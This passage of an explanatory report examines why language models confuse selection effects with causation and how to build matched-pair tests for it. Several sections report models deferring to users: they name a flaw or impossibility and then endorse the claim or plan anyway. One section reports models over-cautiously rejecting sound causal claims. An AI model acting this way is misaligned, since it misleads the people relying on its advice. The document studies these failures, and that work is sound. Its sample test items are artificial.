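The newer models mostly wrote out their working, which accounts for part of the improvement. When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, its rate of tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but many of the new answers were wrong in other ways, and only 28% were correct. Later training changed more than the habit of showing work, since ChatGPT-4 was still right 88% of the time when told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation.

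A study from July 2026 suggests that models still make such errors. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user who wants to get a car washed 50 metres from home and asks whether to drive or walk. Versions of Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance is so short. That advice would be sensible if only the user had to cover the 50 metres, but the car has to get there too.

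Wu and colleagues built 1,145 requests of this sort, each with an impossibility hidden among numbers that suggest a calculation. For example, someone plans to carry water in a slotted spoon or fill an electric car at a petrol station. A response passed only if it pointed out the problem and did not go on to plan around it. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%, and the lowest, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 8.8%. All 12 models failed the same 207 requests.

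These scores also come from a selected set, because Wu and colleagues kept a request only after a model had failed it, using four of the 12 tested models for this screening. The scores therefore describe performance on requests chosen for being hard. Reading them as the rate of such mistakes in everyday use would be a version of the error this reference is about, and Wu and colleagues warn against it. They are less careful when they describe each extra figure in a request as eroding performance. Requests with more figures did have lower pass rates, but the comparison is between different requests, which may have differed in other ways, and not between versions of one request with figures added.

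Some responses mentioned the impossibility and then produced the plan anyway. For four models, Wu and colleagues asked about the bare fact in these cases, without the errand and its numbers, and more than 90% of the answers were correct. In these cases, at least, the models had the relevant knowledge, but the framing of the task kept them from using it. The researchers did not run this check on responses that never mentioned a problem, which may have a different explanation.

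The car wash requests test missed preconditions, not selection conditions, so they too bear on the confusion by analogy. In all of these studies, "attribute substitution" describes a pattern in the answers, where the question was A and the output would have been a good answer to B. The term doesn't establish that the model worked out B, or that anything inside it resembles an impression that a check failed to catch. Hagendorff and colleagues say that they use words like "intuition" for convenience and that models typically work in fundamentally different ways from people. Several quite different processes could produce the pattern.

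### Word associations

A model might give the wrong answer because the words of the question often appear near the words of that answer. Next-word prediction, the main part of a language model's training, rewards learning such regularities. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) show in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that these regularities affect models' answers even in tasks where they should be irrelevant. Decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet is purely mechanical, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When the task was to reverse the order of a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

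Codex behaved similarly. Programmers more often need the sum of several squares than the square of a sum, and when Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for operations in the less usual order, its accuracy fell from 50% to 17%. When switching the order caused an error, Codex wrote the more usual calculation three quarters of the time. They also suggest that Codex may have followed misleading function names because, in the code it learned from, a function's name often indicates its contents better than its description does.

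Advice also follows familiar patterns. Business writing often moves from what successful firms have in common to what the reader should do, and published research sometimes describes a correlation as a cause. If association explains the confusion, it should be worst when the mistaken advice is a common sentence, and it should shrink when a test states the same facts with invented terms or unusual phrasing.

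One set of results is weaker support for this explanation than it seems. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, removed the phrases that trigger the tempting answers, such as "more than" in the bat-and-ball puzzles, and GPT-3 then got between 86% and 100% right, depending on the type of puzzle. But saying that the bat costs $1, rather than $1 more than the ball, also creates a different and easier problem, so the results can't show whether GPT-3 did well because the trigger was gone or because the problem was easier.

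### Training text as a selected sample

The text a model learns from is already selected, because someone had to think its subjects worth writing about. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, argues that this can teach a model links that don't exist in the world. Girls and boys were born in about equal numbers in both 1801 and 2001. But a person needs some public recognition to appear in Wikipedia, and for most of history women had less access to recognition than men. Suppose that men make up 90% of the people with pages who were born in 1801, and 60% of those born in 2001. Year of birth then helps to predict gender among people in Wikipedia, although it doesn't in the population. Recognition is a collider here, as being hired was in the example of the firm that hired people for either of two strengths.

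McMilin tested two early models, BERT and RoBERTa, on sentences with a missing word, such as one saying that somebody was a teenager in 1953. Nothing in such a sentence indicates the person's gender. McMilin used 60 sentences for each year tested between 1801 and 2001, and the probabilities of male and female pronouns shifted with the year. The probabilities also shifted with the country when the sentences named a place instead of a year.

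A person can say "among people in Wikipedia" and set that condition aside when the question is about everyone. A model trained only on the filtered text has no unfiltered text to compare it with, so the link between date and gender appears to hold for everyone. More text filtered the same way won't help, just as more replies would not have helped with the trainees' reported incomes.

*Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022) extends the tests to models up to GPT-3.5. Model size made little difference, even over a more than thousandfold range, while later training on instructions and human preferences seemed to matter more. McMilin also argues that such links affect an answer mainly when the text leaves the answer open. If a sentence makes the person's gender clear, the date should have almost no influence, and in simulated data it has almost none.

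This account explains how a model could learn a pattern that an unstated filter created. It less clearly explains why a model would misread a filter that the user has stated. It also overlaps with the account based on word associations, because a model trained on filtered text would learn to associate "1801" with "he". McMilin adds a claim about where that association came from. Nobody has tested this claim in these models by changing the filter, which would mean training one model on text about everyone in a made-up population and another on text about only the people who became well known.

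### Predicting what successful people did

Another argument is that even when the training text is complete, next-word prediction estimates a different probability from the one the user needs. Given a text about someone who found a job, a model tends to supply what people who found jobs had usually done, which reflects P(action | success). Someone who asks "What should I do to find a job?" needs P(success | do(action)).

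The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose that 1,000 people are looking for work.

| | People | Found a job | Success rate | Share of all who found a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent out mass applications | 950 | 57 | 6% | 74% |
| Asked former colleagues | 50 | 20 | 40% | 26% |

Mass applications were the job-search method that worked least often, but most people who found a job had sent them because nearly everyone did. A perfect predictor asked what a successful job-seeker did would therefore be right to name mass applications, even though that answer would be bad advice for someone looking for a job.

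Bayes' theorem shows how to correct for popularity:

P(success | action) = P(action | success) × P(success) / P(action)

Dividing each method's share among the successful by its share among everyone ranks the methods by P(success | action), because P(success) is the same for both. The result is 0.74 / 0.95, or about 0.8, for mass applications and 0.26 / 0.05, or 5.2, for asking colleagues. This still doesn't give P(success | do(action)), because people who have former colleagues to ask may be more experienced, and so more likely to be hired whatever they do.

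The argument also applies less neatly to chat models than to systems trained only to predict text, because developers train chat models further on instructions and on people's ratings of their answers. McCoy and colleagues deliberately left the effects of that training aside. Even without it, a good predictor would usually continue "What should I do?" with the kind of advice people write, sound or not, because in ordinary text that question is usually followed by advice rather than a biography. If the argument is right, the confusion should be strongest before the further training, and a model's recommendations should change with how common an action is among successful people, even when the action's success rate stays the same.

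### The presumption that a clause matters

People usually mention a detail for a reason. If a manager says, "Among the firms that survived, most had cautious owners. How should I run mine?", a listener can reasonably assume that the manager thinks caution had something to do with survival. A model trained on human conversation might produce answers that fit the same assumption. If so, its error comes less from poor causal reasoning than from accepting a causal claim that the user seemed to be making.

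Models show this tendency when a question has a false premise. Hagendorff and Fabi asked GPT-3 questions such as where whales have their gills. It accepted the premise in 72% of cases, although separate questions showed that it had the necessary knowledge every time. GPT-4 accepted the premise in only 8% of cases. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that people rarely answer a question by challenging it, in speech or in writing, so training text contains few examples of such replies. The responses in the car wash study that pointed out an impossibility and then helped with the plan also fit this explanation.

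Kahneman considered this possibility for his own participants, who may have answered the question as they understood it. It is harder to dismiss here because a request for advice that cites survivors is ambiguous. An answer counts as the confusion only if the user has made clear that the clause describes which cases were counted. If the presumption explains the confusion, adding a sentence such as "I mention survival only because our database has no records of firms that closed" should reduce it.

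### Telling the explanations apart

Under each account, a different change should matter most. The predictions below are inferences from the accounts, and no known study has made these comparisons for selection conditions.

| Explanation | Same facts in invented or unusual words | A sentence explaining why the clause is there | A popular action made rarer, with success rates unchanged | Training text that covers everyone |
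|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | Fewer errors | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Selected training text | Fewer errors | Little change | Little change | Fewer errors |
| Predicting what successful people did | Little change | Little change | Recommended less often | Little change |
| Presumption that the clause matters | Little change | Fewer errors | Little change | Little change |

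Researchers could test the first three changes on any model by editing its prompts, and the next section describes how to replace meaningful words without altering the problem. The last change requires small models trained for the purpose. Adding the explanatory sentence is the easiest change to try, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Nisbett's results suggest that mentioning a sampling procedure prompts people to think statistically, and it might have the same effect on a model whether or not the presumption caused the error. A fair comparison would therefore include a sentence that mentions sampling but gives no reason for the clause.

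The accounts are also compatible, and how much each explains may differ from one model to another. In the car wash study, 44% of GLM-5.1's responses noted the impossibility and then went along with the request. That is hard to explain by a missing association and looks more like deference to the user. MiniMax-M2.7 raised no objection in 59% of its responses. A sentence explaining the clause might help a model like GLM-5.1 a good deal but a model like MiniMax-M2.7 very little.

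## How to build a test for the confusion

A model that correctly answers one question about a selection condition may have worked out what the condition does, or it may treat every clause beginning with "among" as a reason for doubt. A matched pair of questions can separate these possibilities. The two questions are alike except for one change that should alter the answer, so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong about at least one.

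### One pair and its answer key

The two versions of this request differ only in the name of a month.

> On 1 March our clinic tossed a coin for each of its 8,000 patients with a skin disease to decide who would get a new drug. On 1 June we phoned all of them to ask whether they had recovered. We send check-up reminders to patients on the drug, and patients who are getting better find it easier to travel to the clinic. I have the June results only for patients who came in for a check-up in [February / April]. Among these patients, 60% of those on the drug had recovered, compared with 70% of those not on it. Each percentage is based on at least 1,000 patients. Should we stop prescribing the drug?

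In the February version, the check-ups took place before anyone had the drug. The coin flips then split these patients into two groups that differed only by chance, and chance would very rarely produce a ten-point gap between groups of this size. So the drug made these patients less likely to recover. In the April version, the check-ups came late enough that the drug and the patients' progress could both have affected who came in. The same figures could therefore come from a drug that helps, harms or does nothing, as in the earlier story of the follow-up visits.

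| | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | The gap shows an effect of the drug | Selection could explain the gap |
| Advice that passes | Stop prescribing the drug to patients like these | Don't stop because of these figures; look at the June results for all 8,000 patients |
| Advice that fails | Ignore the gap because it is only selection (over-correction) | Stop, because the drug lowers recovery (the confusion) |

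The tester should decide how to score borderline replies before running any model. A reply to the February version shouldn't fail for adding, correctly, that patients who skip check-ups could respond differently. If a reply to the April version suggests pausing prescriptions until the full results are in, a sensible rule is to fail it only if it treats the ten-point gap as evidence of harm. A reply that says the April figures prove the drug works should fail too.

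The figures, the disease and the question stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between a model's two replies. Changing only the month also avoids giving the answer away. If a tester instead made 100 unsound requests by inserting a sentence about follow-up visits into 100 sound ones, a model could score well by detecting the inserted sentence without using its meaning.

*ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a problem of this kind in tests of whether a model can tell if a set of passages contains every step needed to answer a question. Testers can break the chain of evidence by replacing a name in one passage. A program that measured only the predictability of each passage's wording, without following the chain, scored the intact version above the broken one in about 99.7% of 2,214 pairs. *ChainCheck* therefore adds a version in which the same replacement appears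 in both linked passages, so the text has been edited but the chain is still intact.

Changing February to January, or April to May, in the clinic's request likewise leaves the right answer unchanged. A model that gives different advice for April and May is reacting to something other than the order of events.

### Sound claims and paired scores

At least half of the requests should contain a sound causal claim, as the February version does. Otherwise a model could get full marks by calling everything selection. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that leading models rejected nearly all the unsound causal claims based on observed patterns, but some also rejected sound ones. This problem was visible only in separate scores for sound and unsound claims, which *CausalT5k* (2026) also uses, and not in overall accuracy.

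An unbalanced answer key can also make a weak model look strong. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test about driving scenes, the right answer to collider questions was often "no". Models that tended to answer "no" did well on these questions and badly on the rest. Across 13 models, scores on the collider questions correlated at −0.62 with overall scores.

Scoring by pairs removes the reward for always giving the same answer when there are two possible labels and each is correct for one item in every pair.

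| How the model answers | Questions right | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "selection" | 50% | 0% |
| Always "effect" | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always correctly | 100% | 100% |

Guessing gets both questions in a pair right 25% of the time (½ × ½). A model can score below 25% on pairs without doing worse than guessing on single questions, since a model that always gives the same answer gets every pair wrong but half the single questions right. Testers should report how many pairs the model answered with "selection" twice and how many with "effect" twice, because these opposite faults need different remedies.

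Accuracy on single questions doesn't determine the pair score. If a model is right on a share *a* of the February versions and a share *b* of the April versions, then

a + b − 1 ≤ share of pairs with both right ≤ the smaller of a and b,

with zero as the lower limit if a + b is less than 1. A model that is right 75% of the time on each half could get anything from 50% to 75% of pairs.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) found a large gap of this kind on a much simpler task. They described a line of people in statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person was in front of another. A second version reworded some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffled them without changing the answer. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly. But among pairs where both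 answers were readable, it got both right in only 56.8% and exactly one right in almost a third.

Pairs like these test whether a model is consistent, as do the January and February versions. They can't replace pairs whose answer changes, because a model that always says "yes" gets both versions right in half of Jiang and Zhai's pairs if the right answers are evenly split between yes and no. A stricter test would use all four months and give credit only when every answer is correct, which would happen one time in 16 for a model guessing at random.

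### Neutral names

A model asked whether smoking raises the risk of cancer can answer from the familiar subject alone, without using the figures in the question. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) measured how much models depend on familiar variable names. They used CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions generated from causal diagrams and stated probabilities, and replaced the variable names with X1, X2 and so on. The numbers and the correct answers stayed the same.

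| Type of question | Models | Accuracy with familiar names | Accuracy with neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 5 small | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Interventions | 9 large | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| Observations | 5 small | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Collider bias (part of interventions) | 5 small | 58.5% | 50.8% |

The drop on collider questions is the result closest to selection conditions, but it is based on only 26 questions, of which models answered an average of two fewer correctly. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers, lost 3.2 points on the intervention questions, about half as much as the large models in the table.

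Yu and Zhou conclude that the models rely more on memorised associations than on causal structure. The small models' results support this. They lost the most accuracy on subjects with a well-known causal story, falling 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on smoking, while they improved by 8.8 on questions about water. Yu and Zhou also argue that the replacement didn't simply make questions harder, because accuracy held steady on observational questions and on CLadder questions that already used made-up words. That argument is weaker, because the small models were scoring at about chance on both sets and had little accuracy to lose.

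The replacement also damaged some sentences. In one example, "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" became a question about "X2 coffee", while the figures in the same question were still for people who "drink coffee". Broken wording may explain part of the loss.

Writing the neutral version by hand, with nouns that fit the grammar, is safer. In the clinic's request, "the new drug" could become "procedure K" and "recovered" could become "reached state R". The words that carry the logic, such as "before", "after" and "only", should stay. Jiang and Zhai found that one model did well with invented words for comparisons, but every model they tested was barely more consistent than chance with invented words for directions, even when the prompt explained how the words worked.

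Using neutral names for the treatments may not make the confusion less common. A familiar name helps when common belief matches the answer key and hurts when it doesn't, so each pair should ideally appear in three settings. In the February version, where the treatment does harm, that result would fit common belief about a tobacco extract, contradict common belief about a vitamin, and do neither for the neutrally named procedure K. If a model does well with tobacco, badly with the vitamin and somewhere in between with procedure K, its answers probably come from associations with the treatment learned in training.

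### Hints and requests for advice

The clinic's request contains a hint, since the sentence about reminders and journeys names two things that affect who comes in. Testers can make the request harder by removing that sentence, or easier by adding "Consider how these patients came to be in the figures". Explaining that selection after a treatment can distort a comparison in a way that selection before a coin toss cannot would make it easier still. The benchmark CausalPitfalls has a similar series of increasingly strong hints. The level of hinting at which a model starts to succeed shows how much prompting it needs.

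Every hint must appear in both halves of a pair, because a hint can push a model toward one answer without making it better at telling the two versions apart. Suppose that without a hint a model gets 90 of 100 February versions and 40 of 100 April versions right, and that with a hint it gets 40 February versions and 90 April versions right. Either way, it answers 65% of the questions correctly and gets at most 40 pairs right, so the hint has replaced the confusion with over-correction. A tester who looked only at the April versions would report that the hint more than doubled the model's score.

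The kind of request also matters. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business scenarios in which a correlation didn't justify a causal claim. Some requests asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and others gave the same statistics and asked for management advice. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a possible confounder. Depending on the model, 91.7–100% of responses were cautious when the model was asked to examine the data, compared with 6.7–18.3% when it was asked for advice.

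In one scenario, firms that adopted AI had cut their labour costs by an average of 15%. Okumura describes the main problem as selection bias by firm size and industry. In this report's terms, though, a feature of firms that affects both adoption and costs is a confounder. None of the 40 responses that gave advice about this scenario was cautious.

A test that asks only for a label could therefore miss the error that matters to users. But Okumura changed two things at once, because the requests to examine the data also told the models to think about causes. That hint has a strong effect, as 71.4–100% of new responses were cautious when Okumura followed up incautious advice by asking the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". Also, none of the six scenarios contained a sound causal claim, so a model that always urged caution would have scored perfectly.

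A fairer comparison would put the clinic's request to the model in two separate conversations. One would end with "Should we stop prescribing the drug?" and the other with "Did the drug make these patients less likely to recover, or could the gap be due to who is in the figures?" The conversations must be separate because the second question hints that the drug may not be the cause. If a model answers the second question correctly for both months but advises the clinic to stop in both cases, it can draw the distinction when asked but doesn't apply it to the decision.

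Someone also has to grade the advice. Okumura used Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models under test, and checked 50 of its grades by hand. The two sets of grades matched in 90% of cases, but all 50 were for advice from Claude Opus 4.7. Graders who can't see which month was in the request are less likely to read the expected answer into a vague reply.

### Pairs with the same evidence and a different question

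Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, built matched pairs the other way round, by repeating the evidence word for word and changing the causal question. In one pair, researchers send randomly chosen households letters reminding them to install smart electricity meters, and use the letters to estimate how the meters affect electricity use. This works only if the letters affect use through the meters alone. But the letters also contain tips on saving energy, and households that couldn't install a meter still used 4.6% less electricity. That finding counts against the assumption that the tips have no effect of their own. It has no bearing on the pair's other question, whether the letters also affect electricity use by pressuring landlords to renovate.

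In another pair, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before one group received a treatment. Those trends support comparing the groups' later results in sixth-grade mathematics, but not in ninth-grade mathematics.

There were 49 pairs of questions, each pair about a different study, from nine families of problem. Five pairs concerned colliders, five people dropping out of randomised trials, and three adjusting for something that happened after treatment. The possible labels were "favors", "challenges", "unresolved" and "wrong target". In every pair, the evidence addressed one question, and the correct label for the other was "wrong target". Two reviewers who hadn't seen the answer key agreed with each other on 95 of the 98 questions, and in 45 of the 49 pairs both reviewers matched the key on both questions.

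Kong and Li gave each question to three small open models and, instead of asking for written answers, recorded the hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that a model computes as it processes the text. They took it from the next-to-last layer at the end of the prompt. They then used 144 separate practice questions to fit a linear classifier that predicts the correct label from those numbers. They counted a pair as recovered if the classifier labelled both questions correctly.

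| Model | Balanced accuracy | Pairs recovered, of 49 | Collider pairs recovered, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.659 | 21 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.658 | 21 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.654 | 18 | 2 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the three labels that were the correct answer to at least one question. A classifier that always chose "wrong target" would be right on half of the questions, but its balanced accuracy would be a third and it would recover no pairs.

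Several checks suggest that the hidden states carry information about how the evidence bears on the question. Classifiers trained on practice questions with scrambled labels did worse. For Qwen2.5, classifiers tested on a family left out of their practice questions still recovered 21 pairs in total. Classifiers that used only features of the text recovered at most four. When Kong and Li removed the evidence from the prompts, the classifier recovered no pairs. It also recovered none when they kept only the evidence, but that was certain in advance because the two prompts in each pair were then identical.

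Qwen2.5's own answer, the highest-scoring of the four options, was correct for both questions in only four of the 49 pairs, and guessing would get about three (49 ÷ 16). A classifier trained on the scores of those four options got both questions right in eight pairs, so lack of practice explains only a small part of the difference between four and 21.

The study doesn't show that any of the models uses the information in its hidden state when it answers, because Kong and Li observed the hidden states but didn't change them to see whether the answers changed. The low score for the answer options suggests that Qwen2.5 makes little use of the information, at least when it must reply with a single letter.

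The numbers are also uncertain. Qwen2.5's 21 pairs amount to 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 57%. Five collider pairs are too few to compare models. Choosing one classifier setting differently raised Qwen3's total from 21 to 29. In a test like the clinic's, about 400 pairs with different stories would narrow the margin of error to roughly five percentage points either way.

### When testers select their own results

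Testers can make the same mistake they are looking for in models. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) gives an example. Some researchers measure whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, but only on problems the model solved correctly.

Pan and Pan gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to GLM-5.3. They then changed one intermediate value in each problem. If the model reached the new correct answer, they took this as a sign that its answer depended on the steps.

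| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| All problems | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

Over all the problems, the model's score is 507/1,000, or 50.7%. If we keep only the problems it first solved correctly, the score is 299/515, or 58.1%. The model is the same in both calculations, so the filter alone adds 7.4 points. Write A for being right after the change and C for being right originally. Pan and Pan show that the gap is always

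Cov(A, C) / P(C) = (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 = 0.074.

The covariance, Cov(A, C), measures how much the two kinds of success go together. The filter would make no difference if they were unrelated or if the model solved every problem.

One likely reason for the gap is that easier problems lead to both kinds of success. Differences in the number of steps that could be changed statistically account for 43% of the gap, and the rest is unexplained. A collider could also contribute, because a model can get the right answer either by following its written steps or by taking a shortcut. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main runs, so they don't attribute the gap to this. All four models that made mistakes on the original problems had a positive gap, but for two of them it could easily have been chance. The results cover only arithmetic.

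The 58.1% is correct for the problems that GLM-5.3 solved, and is misleading only if someone presents it as a score for the model's reasoning in general. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every problem where possible, and stating which ones a score covers. If someone testing the clinic's request drops every pair in which the model misread a percentage, in order to isolate its causal reasoning, the remaining pairs will probably be the easier ones, so the score for all pairs should appear first.

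Refusals can filter results in a similar way. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compares versions of a model on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The versions declined different questions, so each one's share of stereotyped answers was calculated over a different set. The researchers had earlier claimed that safety training raised this share, but when they retested the claim, the rise was no larger than they would expect from the change in which questions the model answered. A test of matched pairs should count refusals as a separate outcome and keep them in the total.

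Selection can also happen before the test begins, when someone checks the questions for errors. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) used language models to look for doubtful answer keys in pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Among the pairs that most human judges supported, the ten models under test scored 18.9 points lower on those the main model-based filter flagged than on those it accepted. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. The models' ranking hardly changed, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed the effect.

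The danger may be greater for selection conditions. If the model checking the key is prone to the confusion, it will mark the correct answer to the April version as wrong and recommend removing the pair. People who know causal inference should therefore check the key without seeing any model's answers, as Kong and Li's reviewers did.

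## What the published tests have found

No known test uses pairs like the clinic's February and April requests, where changing the selection condition changes the right advice. Several published tests include selection among other causal problems, and others measure skills needed to answer the clinic's requests.

### Berkson's paradox in a table of patients

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalPitfalls, a benchmark covering 15 kinds of causal problem, including Berkson's paradox. In its main example of the paradox, a data set records whether each person has disease A, whether they have disease B, and whether they are in hospital. Neither disease affects the other, but both can lead to hospital admission.

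To get full marks, an answer must identify being in hospital as a common effect, state the assumption that the diseases are independent, propose a valid correction such as inverse probability weighting, and conclude that the diseases are not really linked. An answer that identifies the bias but omits some of the rest gets partial marks, and one that relies on the raw association gets none.

Each model was tested in two ways. In direct prompting, it received the raw data and could not run code. With code, it received the column names and ten rows, wrote a program to analyse the full data set, and interpreted the output. The table compares four of the ten models on Berkson's paradox and on Simpson's paradox, where the third variable was always a confounder.

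| Model | Berkson, direct | Berkson, with code | Simpson, direct | Simpson, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 36.0% | 48.0% | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 15.2% | 18.4% | 36.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2% | 18.4% | 30.3% | 47.4% |
| Average of all ten models | 10.8% | 17.3% | 30.6% | 40.8% |

In direct prompting, Berkson's paradox had the second-lowest average of the 15 kinds of problem. These are the only published scores found for selection alone on a test of this kind. However, a low score may mean an incomplete answer rather than a mistaken one. A model that replied "both diseases put people in hospital, so this link tells you nothing about whether one causes the other" would have avoided the confusion but lost marks for proposing no correction. If the rows include people outside hospital, as the yes-or-no column suggests,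 a model could also reach the right conclusion by comparing everyone, but lose marks for not mentioning the collider. Du and colleagues limited replies to 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words, which left little room for a full statistical analysis.

The grading adds some noise. GPT-4o marked the answers, and three doctoral students in statistics re-marked 150 of them. In the category that contains both paradoxes, their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 8% of the available marks. That is a lot for a single answer when the average score is 10.8%, although errors in opposite directions would partly cancel over many answers.

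Every data set for Berkson's paradox contains a false link, so a model that attributed every link to selection would always reach the right conclusion. The scores therefore can't measure over-correction.

Du and colleagues also wrote five versions of each question, with fewer and fewer hints. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and asks whether the paradox is present, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Over all 15 kinds of problem, o4-mini's score in direct prompting fell from 60.72% on the easiest versions to 17.75% on the hardest. With code it fell less, from 56.73% to 32.84%. Part of the fall may have little to do with causal reasoning, because the easy versions also specify what the answer should include. The easiest version for Simpson's paradox asks for adjusted rates, confidence intervals and a recommendation, which a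 model could leave out unless asked. A real user's question is closer to the hardest version, because users who can already name the collider have little need to ask.

Running code helped the stronger models most. Averaged over all problems, GPT-4.1 rose from 25.24% to 37.32% and o4-mini from 40.72% to 43.03%, but Mistral-7B fell from 14.43% to 7.65% because its programs often failed. With one chance to fix each program, Mistral-7B reached 17.55%. Code gives exact counts, but it doesn't determine which rows to compare or what the comparison means. That may be why o4-mini missed half the marks for Berkson's paradox even when it could run code.

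In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Du and colleagues made up data on a drink, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. The drink improved health in one data set and harmed it in another. They presented each data set twice, once with the drink named HealthPlus and once with it named UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful with both data sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases. The experiment is tiny and concerns confounding rather than selection, but it is a clear case of a model answering an easier question, namely what a drink with that name is probably like.

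### Naming a flaw and accepting the claim anyway

A model can also notice the problem but fail to account for it in its answer. *CausalT5k* measures this failure separately. The benchmark has 5,147 short scenarios, each with a causal claim to judge. Its unsound claims fall into ten types, four of them classed as selection. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Unsound claim | Why the figures mislead |
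|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | Most members who answered our survey have lost weight, so our gym makes people lose weight | Members who lost weight were keener to answer |
| Survivorship bias | Firms that are still trading borrowed heavily, so borrowing helps firms survive | The firms that failed may have borrowed just as heavily |
| Healthy user bias | People who take vitamins live longer, so vitamins lengthen life | People who take vitamins may also smoke less |
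| Regression to the mean | The pupils with the worst marks improved after coaching, so the coaching worked | Some of them had just had a bad day, and would have improved anyway |

Healthy user bias is confounding in the terms used here, because a healthy lifestyle affects both whether people take the vitamins and how long they live. The benchmark's published results, including the appendices, don't give separate scores for any of the four types. In an analysis of the 42 cases that at least four of six models got wrong, other types were the most common, mainly confounding with intermediate steps and distorted information. That is weak evidence that selection was not the worst problem for these models.

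Two worked examples in the appendices do concern selection. In the first, a character points out that regression to the mean could explain the results of a training programme. The claim is that this settles whether the programme worked. All six models accepted the claim, but it is false because settling the question requires a control group. Berkson and Fisher made the same mistake about tobacco.

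The second example is less convincing. It claims that the German government caused the hyperinflation of the early 1920s by printing money to cover its deficits. The answer key labels this survivorship bias because the story follows only the policy the government chose. All six models accepted the claim, and the benchmark's notes describe their accounts as historically accurate. But nobody picked Germany out of a set of survivors, and a well-supported cause doesn't become doubtful just because we can observe only one course of events. A model that accepts this claim may be right, and the answer key may be an over-correction.

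Across all types, the benchmark measured how often models accepted an association as the answer to a question about intervention. On 1,360 scenarios with a tempting correlation, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-5.2, a newer model, it was 3.7%. The correct answer was to reject the causal claim in every scenario, so a model that rejected all causal claims would have had a perfect score.

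On another set of 1,000 scenarios, the researchers compared each model's explanation with its final answer. About half the time, the model named the flaw in the claim and then failed to act on it. The last column below divides the second figure by the first.

| Model | Named the flaw | Named it but did not act on it | Share of named flaws not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | 51.1% | 66% |
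| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 47.9% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 51.0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 49.5% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2% | 55.2% | 63% |

In one scenario, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates. GPT-4o agreed that national wealth drives both, but still concluded that the evidence "weakly supports a positive relationship" between eating chocolate and winning prizes. Some responses in the car wash study also raised an objection and then gave a plan that ignored it. Kong and Li's small models may have a related problem, since their hidden states contained information that their answers didn't reflect.

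Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at rejecting associations, but it was also the model that most often named a flaw and then failed to act on it. The two results come from different scenarios and measure different things. To reject an association, a model only has to answer no, but to act on a flaw it has named, its conclusion must also agree with its explanation, so a hedged endorsement like GPT-4o's counts as a failure. Naming more flaws also creates more chances to fail. GPT-3.5 failed to act on a larger share of the flaws it named, but it named fewer, so its overall figure is lower than Claude's. These differences may not account for the whole gap, and measuring how much they explain would require scoring both things on the same scenarios.

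The difference matters a great deal to someone asking for advice. A reply could warn of selection in its second paragraph and still recommend the misguided policy in its last. It would count as having noticed the problem, but a busy manager may read only the recommendation.

### Rejecting sound claims and giving way to the user

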